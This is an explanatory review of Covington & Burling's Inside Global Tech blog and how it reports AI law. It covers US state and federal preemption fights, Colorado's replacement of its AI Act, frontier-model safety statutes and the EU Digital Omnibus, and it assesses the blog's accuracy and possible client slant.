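# Inside Global Tech: Covington &amp; Burling's blog on AI law and regulation

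## What is Inside Global Tech, and who writes it?

Inside Global Tech is a blog about technology law and policy published by Covington & Burling, an international law firm that advises and represents technology companies. The firm's lawyers write it, and it is free to read. Its coverage of artificial intelligence follows the White House, Congress, US state legislatures, the European Union and regulators in other countries, such as Singapore. The posts are usually short and appear soon after the events they describe. The blog was still running in autumn 2026, when Covington posted a summary of US developments in that year's third quarter.

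On the "About" page, Covington addresses the blog to companies, "whether they are developing technology or deploying technology in their business operations", and says they face more regulation, shifting policy and risks that nobody can yet measure. It adds that businesses and investors "need legal counsel with wide-ranging experience and deep industry knowledge", then describes its own technology practice. Journalists, academics and legislative staff can also read the posts, but Covington does not mention them.

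Covington labels the site "Attorney Advertising" in its footer. Professional rules in some American states, including New York, require that label on lawyers' promotional material. It has no bearing on whether a given post is accurate, but it does mark the blog as marketing. The firm pays for the blog, makes it free to read, and presumably hopes that some readers will become clients. The posts are also not legal advice. In the notice on its political-law blog, Covington offers its text "for educational purposes only" and warns that reading it creates no attorney-client relationship, though the notice names a different Covington blog.

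AI is only part of the blog's coverage. The menu headings are FCC, Data, AI, IoT, Media/Telecom and Online Safety. The FCC is the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, telephone networks and the radio spectrum in the United States. IoT is the "Internet of Things", meaning cars, appliances and other devices with a network connection. A long index under the menu includes topics such as satellites, robocalls, sports betting, patents and quantum computing. The index has become untidy, with separate topics for "Quantum", "Quantum Computing" and "Quantum Technologies", and a post on the AI developments of February 2025 listed under "Uncategorized".

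The share of posts about AI varies from month to month. Of ten posts that Covington listed in July 2026, three were wholly about AI law or governance (an Illinois statute, a draft bill in Congress and a Singaporean framework) and three more touched on it. The other four dealt with vehicle safety, encryption, internet telephony in California and a British plan to keep children under 16 off social media. From late July to mid-September, Covington ran seven posts in a row that did not have AI as their main subject. They covered child safety online in the EU, the price of political advertising, radio spectrum for rocket launches, and a ban on foreign-made power inverters and robots. Someone who subscribes only for AI will skip many posts, but Covington also offers email alerts on AI and connected devices through its *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit*, a page on the firm's main website. The page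 also describes the legal services the firm sells on those subjects.

### The earlier name

The blog used to be called Inside Tech Media. Covington evidently renamed it and kept the old posts, since two posts now on Inside Global Tech appeared elsewhere under the earlier name. One is an article on robotics regulation by Choi, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2022), part of which the news site PYMNTS republished in 2022 with "Inside Tech Media" beside the authors' names. The other is an October 2020 post about a report from the US patent office, which is labeled Inside Tech Media in an older edition of Covington's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit*.

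The blog probably changed its name some time between April 2023 and January 2024. In the older toolkit, the former name appears next to an item that seems to date from April 2023. By January 18, 2024, *U.S. Tech Legislative, Regulatory & Litigation Update* (Johnson, Xenakis and colleagues, 2024) was referring readers to "the Covington Inside Global Tech blog". The old name still appears in the web address of the house account under which Covington publishes unsigned notices.

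The archive goes back at least to February 2019, nearly four years before the release of ChatGPT. That month, Covington posted on the security of networked sensors and, five days later, on an executive order on AI that President Trump had just signed.

### One text, several addresses

Covington runs fourteen blogs, most of them on a single practice area or region, such as competition, class actions, energy, government contracts or Africa. Two of them overlap heavily with Inside Global Tech. Inside Privacy covers data privacy and cybersecurity, and Global Policy Watch covers public policy around the world. A post about a law on software that screens job applicants could reasonably go on any of the three.

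Covington often puts the full text on one blog and a few lines with a link on another. When the White House issued an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", Covington published its analysis on Inside Privacy and posted a brief notice on Inside Global Tech that "our colleagues" had discussed the order on the other blog. It handled Kenya's national AI strategy the same way, with the full article on its Africa blog. Covington has also sent readers of Inside Privacy to Inside Global Tech for a draft Texas bill on AI and for a timetable of the Biden administration's AI deadlines. A person who searches only Inside Global Tech will therefore probably learn that a major federal document on AI exists, but may have to go elsewhere to find out what is in it.

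The other method is cross-posting, which means publishing the same post on more than one of the firm's blogs or on a syndication site that collects legal writing. LexBlog, which designed Covington's blogs and provides their platform, runs one such site. The National Law Review, a legal news outlet, also carries articles from Inside Privacy. A cross-posted item can itself be only a pointer to another Covington blog. The January 2024 piece by Johnson and colleagues is a three-sentence notice, first published on Inside Privacy and then copied to LexBlog, that directs readers to a longer post on Inside Global Tech. A search engine may well return all three pages, but only the longer post has substantial content.

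Covington's July 2026 post on the Illinois law is on Inside Global Tech, and the same text is on a site called American Legal Blogger. The two copies are one source for anyone checking a fact, because any mistake the lawyers made will be in both.

### What a post looks like

That Illinois post, at a little over 600 words, is typical of the blog's most common format. The first sentence gives the date of signing, the governor's name and the act's number, and compares the act with earlier ones in New York and California, linking to Covington's posts on both. The second gives the dates on which the duties begin. The post then explains who has to comply, namely companies that train the most computationally demanding AI models, and highlights the one requirement that neither earlier law contains.

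Seven bullet points follow. The first six cover types of duty: safety frameworks, transparency reports, audits, incident reports, registration with the state, and protection for employees who raise concerns. The last covers enforcement, including who may sue and how large the penalties are. A company lawyer could easily turn the duties into a checklist. The bullets also continue the comparison with the other states, at one point distinguishing between requiring a developer to describe its "approach" to a risk and requiring it to describe how it "handles" one. The post ends with the authors' biographies. It contains no interviews, no account of the arguments for and against the law in the legislature, and no opinion on whether Illinois was wise to pass it.

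Lawyers will recognise this pattern from the client alert, a short note in which a law firm tells clients and prospective clients about a legal change and what it may require of them. Large firms publish many of these, and several often cover the same law within days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), labelled "Client Alert" and published nine days after the signing, opens with the same new requirement that Covington picked out, the compulsory outside audit. Older alerts ended with a list of people to contact. Covington (2021) closed one, on technology policy under the new administration, with the telephone numbers and email addresses of eight members of its technology practice. The blog instead provides biographies with an email link.

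Not every post follows this plan. Some are long guides, some are notes from the firm's conferences, and the quarterly updates cover three months of American news. Covington has revised a few posts, and on several telecoms posts from late 2025 it put the date of the update above the original publication date.

The blog is for people who know some law, and it seldom explains basic terms. A bill is a proposal before a legislature; it becomes law once the legislature has passed it and, usually, the president or governor has signed it. Choi and colleagues reported in their robotics article that only 2% of the federal bills with AI provisions became law, compared with 20% of such bills in the states in 2021, so a bill in Congress that makes headlines will usually not become law. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it needs no vote in Congress.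 Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It comes up constantly on the blog because several states have passed AI laws while members of Congress and the White House argue over whether to override them. A developer is the company that builds an AI system, and a deployer is the company or public body that uses it on people. Many AI laws give the two different duties, and the firm's "About" page divides its readers in much the same way.

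### The authors

Covington's posts end with biographies that tell readers a fair amount about who is writing, but the firm revises them after publication. According to the biography now under the January 2024 notice, Jayne Ponder regularly advises clients on the Colorado AI Act, which Colorado did not enact until that May. The Illinois post is two and a half years newer, but its copy on American Legal Blogger has what look like older biographies, in which Ponder is still an associate and AI is not mentioned. The biographies are therefore good evidence of an author's line of work, but not of what the author was doing the week a post appeared.

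Jennifer Johnson, who is named on both posts, is a partner specialising in communications, media and technology, and co-chairs the firm's technology industry group and its AI and Internet of Things groups. Johnson's clients include technology companies, television companies and trade associations. Johnson also helps clients pursue "strategic business and policy objectives" before Congress and the FCC, which has its own heading on the blog's menu. Ponder works on privacy and AI law, drafting consumer notices, designing compliance programmes, and defending companies in cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission or state attorneys general. Vanessa Lauber, the third person named on American Legal Blogger's copy of the Illinois post, is an associate in New York who helps companies set up internal rules for building and using AI.

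Several of the authors used to work in government. Nicholas Xenakis managed staff and directed legislative work as general counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and now advises clients on public policy and represents them in congressional investigations. Matthew Shapanka, also a former Senate committee counsel, represents clients before legislatures. Shayan Karbassi worked in the US intelligence community. Matthew DelNero, a former senior FCC official, has written for the firm on internet regulation. Jadzia Pierce, by contrast, was Microsoft's data protection officer, overseeing the company's compliance with data protection law.

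People with these careers know how a committee drafts a bill and what a regulator is likely to ask for, which is much of why their posts are worth reading. They also take part in the process they describe. Ponder helps clients argue their case in rulemakings, the procedures in which an agency drafts a regulation and invites comment on it. Olivia Dworkin, who advises makers of drugs and medical devices, drafts comments on proposed legislation. The firm advertises such work, and its profile in the National Law Review's *Inside Privacy Blog at Covington and Burling* says that its privacy lawyers "have helped write landmark legislation". The three-sentence notice of January 2024 also mentions that some of the developments gave companies an opportunity "for participation and comment". The biographies describe clients by industry but don't name them, so someone reading a post about a bill cannot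 tell whether the lawyers who wrote the post were also working for a company that wanted the bill changed.

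## How does it report American AI law, federal and state?

Congress has passed no general AI law, so much of the blog's American coverage concerns state laws and federal attempts to override them. Covington's lawyers tend to write about the same measure at several stages, from a leaked draft or committee vote to the final signature, so anyone reading months later needs to know which stage a post describes.

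### Federal preemption

Covington was already following preemption in 2025, when House Republicans got a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws through committee. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, then let a version stay in a budget bill, and Covington warned in a headline on Inside Global Tech that passage was still in doubt. In July the Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

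The White House then drafted an executive order against state AI laws, which news outlets reported on November 19, 2025. In a post the next day, *White House Drafts Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, Shapanka and Gweon (2025) described the draft as a significant escalation. According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), work on the order then apparently stopped for a while, as Congress again failed to pass a moratorium.

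President Trump signed the final version of the executive order on December 11. *President Trump Signs Executive Order to Block State AI Laws* (Shapanka and Gweon, 2025), published the next day, describes each of its instructions. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Secretary to identify the "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. White House staff were to draft a federal preemption law that would not preempt state rules on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI.

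Most of that is in the order itself, but Shapanka and Gweon add an informed guess about which state laws it targets. They infer that the FCC standard might be aimed at California's law on frontier models, because the November draft called that law "complex and burdensome", though the final order does not say so. They connect the FTC instruction with Colorado's AI Act, because the order's statement of purpose claims that the Act pushes models towards false results.

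Shapanka and Gweon's headline is less careful than their article. It says the president signed an order "to Block State AI Laws", and they call the order the "AI Preemption EO" throughout, though an executive order cannot by itself displace a state law. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) states this limit near the top and explains that only Congress can override state laws, by legislation. Shapanka and Gweon reached much the same practical conclusion further down, writing that states would "generally be free to continue enacting and enforcing new AI laws". They also thought Congress was unlikely to replace the state laws with national standards any time soon.

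That forecast has held for a year, despite several proposals. Early in 2026, Covington wrote about two competing plans for a nationwide AI law, one from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and one from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their own draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would make developers of the most advanced models disclose and reduce risks. It would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the ban would last three years.

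Covington's post on Inside Global Tech came a month later, on July 6, and mainly covered the draft's hostile reception. Many House Democrats thought the draft took too much power from the states, while many House Republicans complained that it left in place state laws on other parts of the AI industry. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance* gives the same account but takes it from Covington, so it doesn't confirm it independently. The Washington Examiner, which covered the draft three weeks before Covington, is a better check. It found opposition among labour and civil society groups as well as in industry, which tends to be obscured when the dispute is described by party.

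At the end of November 2026, it was still unsettled whether federal law would preempt state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The midterm elections have changed the politics, but perhaps not the result. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, observed that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but that anything they pass must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections, though a federal standard could follow.

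The White House could act on AI and cybersecurity without Congress. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the order on "advanced" AI that Covington analysed on Inside Privacy. Digital Watch's *White House launches new AI security framework for frontier models* reports that several departments got 30 days to begin adding protections for government networks and critical infrastructure. The order also called for a clearinghouse where agencies and companies could share information about software flaws found by AI tools. The administration launched it on July 14 as "Gold Eagle".

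Covington's article on the launch, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, appeared on both Inside Privacy and Inside Global Tech. The lawyers traced the clearinghouse to the June order, listed the officials responsible, with the Treasury Secretary in the lead, and relied on the White House's announcement to describe what it does. They also connected it with guidance on reporting software flaws that American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies issued the day after the launch. They advised organisations that make or depend on software to consider monitoring developments, which gives those organisations little to act on. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) were readier to suggest a cause in *White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. They thought the White House was responding to the release of powerful new models and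 to worries about how fast those models could find flaws.

### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 and asked the legislature the same day to amend it. On March 17, 2026, he released a draft replacement, which no legislator had yet introduced. Three Covington lawyers explained the draft on Inside Global Tech ten days later.

The 2024 Act, which was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, covered "high-risk AI systems" that make or help make "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether to hire them. Developers and deployers would both have had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Act also required risk management, impact assessments and incident reports. An employer, for example, would have had to check its screening software for bias before anyone complained.

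Polis's draft replaced those requirements with notices and records. It also replaced "high-risk AI system" with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), defined as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to make or help make decisions about individuals. That definition could cover much ordinary software, but the draft exempted some summarisation tools, chatbots with acceptable use policies, and other technologies that do not rely on machine learning. It also excluded routine, low-stakes decisions.

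Even then, the duties would apply only where ADMT "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

Suppose an employer receives 300 applications for a job and uses software to score each one. If a recruiter reads only the 30 with the highest scores, the software has materially influenced the rejection of the other 270. If the software only copies names and telephone numbers into a spreadsheet, its use is clerical and the draft does not apply. The case is harder if the recruiter reads all 300 applications and can see the scores, because the employer might say that the scores changed nothing and a rejected applicant would have trouble showing otherwise.

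Where the draft clearly applies, the employer would have to tell applicants that it uses automated decision-making technology in hiring, either directly or through a prominent public notice. A rejected applicant could then learn what part the software played, correct any wrong personal data and ask for a human to review the decision. The employer would have to keep records for three years from the decision. The software's developer would have to tell the employer about its intended uses, limitations and training data, and would also have to keep records. Under the draft, the people affected would therefore have to do more of the work of spotting bad decisions.

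The Covington lawyers described these differences precisely, including some that a quick summary would miss. They noted that the draft expressly counted employees and job applicants as consumers and divided liability between developer and deployer according to fault. Only the state attorney general could enforce it, and a company would get 90 days to cure a violation. They also said that some of the draft's definitions were arguably broader than those in the 2024 Act, even though its exceptions and lighter duties made it less demanding in other respects.

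They called the draft's future "far from certain", with good reason, since Colorado's legislators had tried to amend the Act in 2025 and managed only to postpone it. But they added that Trump's December order, which singled out the Colorado Act for criticism, could help a rewrite pass. This forecast was hard to get wrong because it allowed for either outcome. Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks after the post and less than seven weeks before the old Act was due to take effect. The timing doesn't show whether federal pressure made the difference.

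The March post is still a clear account of what Polis proposed and how far it departed from the 2024 Act. But the 90-day cure period, the three-year rule on records and the wording of the "materially influences" test are terms of a draft, and employers in Colorado must follow the act that Polis signed.

### Three laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that covers a far smaller group of companies. The Illinois act defines a frontier developer as one that trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because the 10^26 threshold measures the amount of computation used in training rather than what the model can do, an efficiently trained model could be dangerous and still fall below it.

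California acted first with SB 53, which the Governor of California (2025) announced on September 29, 2025, and which took effect at the start of 2026. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers* describes as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Covington reported on Inside Global Tech that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after securing several commitments from the legislature. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026.

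The comparison in Covington's Illinois post is useful to a company that has already prepared for California's law. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they handle the most serious risks from their models. The deadlines, penalties and rules on outside checks differ. The New York figures below come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments news site.

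| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits and transparency reports a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Penalties | Civil penalty, enforced by the attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Up to $1 million, or $3 million at the higher tier |

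A company that discovers a serious incident on a Monday morning has until Thursday to tell Illinois and New York, and well over a week longer to tell California. Most companies would probably work to the shortest deadline everywhere. Illinois's audit requirement is a bigger change, because California and New York largely let developers describe their own precautions, while Illinois will make them pay an outsider to examine those precautions. Audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Covington's post on Inside Global Tech, a year later than readers might expect from the headline and signing date alone.

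### California's bills of autumn 2026

At the end of August 2026, California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom more than 20 AI bills. Miller (2026), in *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor*, reported that the bills dealt with particular sectors, such as employment, health care and education, rather than AI as a whole.

Covington's lawyers summarised the employment bills on Inside Global Tech when Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto them, which gave companies several weeks' warning of rules they might have to follow. After the signing, the lawyers wrote again to set out what employers must do from the new year. They also published a round-up of recent ADMT laws for employers.

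The best known of the bills is SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It prohibits an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the result. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, found no other state with such a ban. They added that the employer must tell the worker it used the system and, on request, describe the data behind the decision. For example, if warehouse software flags a packer as too slow, the employer can't let the software dismiss the packer automatically, and a manager who dismisses the packer mainly because of the flag must find other evidence that supports it. Colorado's March draft would not have prohibited either dismissal, but it would have given the packer an explanation and a chance to ask for human review.

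Covington's lawyers counted three new laws on AI in employment, all signed on September 30. The date is right, but Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) lists four laws: SB 947; SB 951, which requires an employer's advance notice of mass layoffs to disclose when AI has substantially caused them; AB 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems; and AB 1331, which generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also quotes a union leader thanking Newsom for "these four first-in-the-nation bills" and giving the same bill numbers. Covington probably left out AB 1331 because a hidden camera in a bathroom need not involve AI. That is reasonable for a post about AI, but employers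 have to comply with AB 1331 too.

The larger count is harder to reconcile. In a separate post, Covington reported that Newsom had signed "over 20 AI-related bills into law in the final days of September", in addition to the laws on children's safety and on ADMT at work. But Miller had used nearly the same figure for a package that included those laws. Both counts could be correct, because people disagree about what makes a bill "AI-related". For example, the governor's AI announcement of September 30 includes AB 1864, a law on gene synthesis.

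"The final days of September" is also too narrow a period for the season's AI laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that on September 9 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system of independent AI verification and a public register of AI auditors. By September 15, Tobey and colleagues were already listing several signed bills, on chatbots as well as audits. Covington itself dates another law, SB 1050, to September 16. That law requires a disclosure when certain advertisements prominently feature a "synthetic performer", and Covington wrote a separate post about it for advertisers.

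None of this would mislead a company that wants to know what SB 947 or SB 1050 requires, but it could mislead someone counting laws or building a timeline. That person would do better to use bill numbers and the governor's announcements, which came out in batches through September. Covington's list covers the bills that became law, while WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) also covers those Newsom vetoed.

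## How does it report the EU AI Act and AI law elsewhere?

The European Union has passed a general AI law, which Congress has not done. Covington's lawyers have followed the EU AI Act closely, but their most detailed posts on it are on Inside Privacy, so someone who reads only Inside Global Tech will miss much of the firm's best European work.

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Bans on certain uses of AI came first, in February 2025, along with a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they work with. Duties for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, followed in August 2025. The next stages concerned high-risk AI systems, which are subject to the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban, including risk management, human oversight and data quality checks. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list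 that includes hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for the products. When the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, hinted in 2025 that it might delay the high-risk stages, Covington's lawyers set out the original dates on Inside Global Tech and warned that the timetable looked uncertain.

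### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the delay on November 19, 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Covington explained on Inside Privacy that the Commission wanted to start the high-risk rules only when technical standards or other guidance were ready, because companies would otherwise have to comply without knowing how regulators would judge them. The rules would still start by fixed final dates if the standards never came. Covington warned that the text would probably change in negotiations.

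Negotiators for the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional deal on May 7, 2026. Covington's second long post, again on Inside Privacy, gave fixed dates.

| | Original Act | November 2025 proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | When standards are ready, or December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
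| Regulated products | August 2, 2027 | When standards are ready, or August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 |

The negotiators also made parts of the package stricter. The Commission had wanted to drop the registration duty for companies that judge their own system too harmless to count as high-risk, even though its use is on the list of high-risk uses. The final law keeps that duty, with a shorter form. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company can now be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million if it fails to give the required information to another business that turns its system into a high-risk one.

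Covington reported one easily misread change well. The Commission had proposed to remove companies' duty to ensure "AI literacy" among their staff. Covington reported in May that the duty would survive in a weaker form, requiring companies to "take measures to support the development of" literacy. Cooley, another law firm, said the change shifted the duty towards the Commission and the member states. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as signed on July 8, supports Covington's reading, since it still puts a duty directly on companies.

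In the May post, Covington also predicted final approval in June and publication in July. Parliament approved the law on June 16, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the European Union (2026) recorded its own adoption on June 29. The law was published on July 24 and took effect on July 27, six days before the old high-risk deadline. Both predictions were right, though the deadline gave the negotiators good reason to hurry.

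### Two products already on sale

The dates are harder to apply than they look in the table. Suppose that since 2025 one company has sold a tool that ranks job applicants and another has sold an image generator.

Hiring is a listed use, but the maker of the ranking tool may never have to meet the high-risk duties, which apply to listed uses from December 2, 2027. Under the signed law, a system that was on the market before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly from then on. The company could sell the same version to new employers in 2029 without meeting the duties. If in 2028 it rebuilt the way the tool scores people, it would probably have to comply in full, including a formal assessment that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

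The law explains this rule in terms of "individual units" of the same "type and model", wording that suits a medical scanner better than software that its maker updates every few weeks. Lawyers will likely have to work out how many small updates add up to a significant change. Covington described the rule in November, when it was still a proposal, but left it out of the May post.

The maker of the image generator gets no such exemption. By December 2, 2026, it had to put a machine-readable mark on its images so that software could detect them as artificial. A rival generator launched in September 2026 had to mark its images from the first day. The new ban on sexual images also took effect on December 2 and can cover general-purpose generators. If users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes, the maker must have reasonable safeguards against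 it. The law's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

A company that relied only on the November post would have planned for February 2, 2027, two months too late for the marking rule. The lawyers had warned that the text could change, and the May post has the right date, but readers had to find that later post.

### Which blog has the AI Act?

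Inside Global Tech probably carried neither of the two long posts. Its list of AI posts for roughly October 2025 to February 2026 does not include the one on the proposal. Its list of technology posts for the first half of 2026 does not include the May post, though this is weaker evidence because Covington could have filed that post under AI alone. The AI posts from July to November 2026 also do not include one about the amendments becoming law.

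Inside Privacy has a separate "AI Act" heading and is the place to look for posts on the Act. They go back at least to the Parliament's votes on the original Act in early 2024. More recent ones cover the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, guidance from Spain's AI regulator, and a dispute over whether AI safety features in phones, drones and home appliances bring those products under the high-risk rules. A company working out whether the Act applies to its product would find these posts more useful than anything on Europe in Inside Global Tech's recent AI listings.

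The division isn't strict, as both blogs carried posts on Italy's AI law of September 2025 and on two Commission consultations that December. A slightly different version of the May post on the Digital Omnibus also appeared on LexBlog. It has an additional author, Marty Hansen, and a clearer heading for the part about the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces some of the Act. The Inside Privacy heading refers to "GPAI Supervision", meaning general-purpose AI, while the LexBlog heading refers to the AI Office's "Expanded Role" in supervising certain systems. The substance is almost identical, but anyone quoting the post should note which copy they used.

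### What Inside Global Tech runs on Europe

Inside Global Tech's own European posts are more often about industrial policy, consultations and business deals than about compliance with the AI Act. In October 2025 it summarised the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, a plan to get more European industries and public bodies to use AI. The strategy has three parts: flagship projects in particular industries, work on problems that several industries share, and a single forum through which companies and others can take part in policymaking. It is a policy document and contains no new legal duties for companies.

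The December post on the two consultations was more immediately useful. One consultation, on the copyright duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, closed on January 9, 2026. The other, on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, closed on January 6. Judging by its place in the blog's listing, the post appeared after December 12, so companies had less than four weeks to respond, including the Christmas holidays. The Digital Omnibus later gave member states an extra year, until August 2, 2027, to set up their sandboxes.

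On June 3, 2026, the Commission published a "Tech Sovereignty Package", meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology suppliers. Inside Global Tech published an "initial, high-level overview" of it. The package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would support more computing capacity in Europe and define what counts as a "sovereign" cloud service. That definition could greatly affect American cloud companies, but the act is only a proposal and could change substantially, as the Digital Omnibus did in six months. Covington later published a more detailed post on the act and discussed sovereignty more broadly on Inside Privacy.

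In autumn 2025, Inside Global Tech published the second part of a three-part series on buying and selling technology companies in the EU and Britain. In it, the lawyers mistakenly wrote that the remaining parts of the AI Act, "on general-purpose AI", were due to enter into force in August 2026. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Before the delay, the parts still due in August 2026 were mainly the transparency rules and the rules for listed high-risk uses. The lawyers may have been thinking of the AI Office's enforcement powers, which did start in August 2026. The sentence was an aside in a piece about mergers, and the blog had given the correct dates earlier that year, but the mistake is a reason to check dates in posts that are mainly about something else.

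### France, Britain and the International AI Safety Report

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, and a government advisory council published a note on July 20, 2026 about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The note discusses where such systems put strain on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and legal and technical measures that might help. Covington's lawyers wrote on Inside Global Tech that the note is exploratory, sets no definitive expectations and does not announce future guidance. They also placed it among similar publications from British, Spanish and Singaporean authorities. The same post ran on Inside Privacy, which had a separate article on the Spanish guidance.

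Covington's *UK Financial Services Regulators' Approach to Artificial Intelligence in 2026* (2026), posted on the site that collects all the firm's blogs, is a good example of its work on a country that has chosen not to write new rules for AI. Britain's financial regulators apply their existing rules instead. The post begins with a January warning from a House of Commons committee that a "wait-and-see" approach could seriously harm consumers and the financial system. The committee wanted stress tests for AI-related shocks and practical guidance by the end of 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority replied, in effect, that it was too early for major changes, though it opened a long-term review.

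The lawyers then covered practical difficulties that banks and insurers had raised with the Bank of England. Some doubted that their usual methods of checking models could cope with widespread use of generative and agentic AI. Others questioned what keeping a "human-in-the-loop" means once software makes more decisions. The post also describes a scheme in which firms try out AI systems in real markets under supervision, and the regulator's concern about chatbots that give financial advice without clearly falling under its rules. It explains the policy argument more fully than the Illinois post explained that state's law, perhaps because there was no new statute to summarise.

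Inside Global Tech's own coverage of Britain in early 2026 was mostly about children online. A March post covered a government consultation that included possible new duties for AI chatbots and a minimum age for social media.

The blog also summarised the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written by more than 100 experts. The report covers what these systems can do, the risks they pose and possible ways to manage those risks. It makes no policy recommendations and is not legally binding. The blog mostly reports laws and official proposals, so this was an unusual choice, but it was useful for lawyers who need to know what the rules are meant to prevent.

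### How global is it?

A rough count is possible from three of the blog's AI listings, which have ten posts each. The first covers about September to November 2025, the second about October 2025 to February 2026, and the third July to November 2026. Two posts appear in both of the first two listings, so there are 28 different posts.

| Period | United States | Europe, including the UK | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
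| September to November 2025 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| July to November 2026 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| All, counting each post once | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The four "other" posts are the one on the safety report, a notice about a Covington event, and pieces on data centre insurance and quantum computing. None of the 28 posts is mainly about a country in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The blog sometimes covers such countries, but its summer 2026 post on Singapore's framework is not in the sample, which also leaves out most of the spring.

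The shift towards the United States in the latest ten posts may be partly seasonal. California's governor signs or vetoes most bills in September, and at least four of the ten posts were mainly about California. The count also understates the firm's European work because it leaves out posts that ran only on Inside Privacy. Still, the name Inside Global Tech somewhat overstates the range of the blog's AI coverage, which is mostly American, with a substantial but irregular European part.

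## How well does it work as a legislative tracker, and does serving clients slant it?

A legislative tracker lists bills and laws with the current status of each. The blog's closest equivalent is the quarterly "U.S. Tech Legislative & Regulatory Update", in which Covington's lawyers summarize three months of American news on AI, automated vehicles and connected devices.

### The quarterly update

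The edition for the second quarter of 2026 starts with Congress and groups the bills there by theme. It then covers the executive branch and then the states, which by the lawyers' count enacted at least 35 AI-related bills, and ends with vehicles and connected devices. The third-quarter edition on Inside Global Tech covers the same technologies and also starts with Congress.

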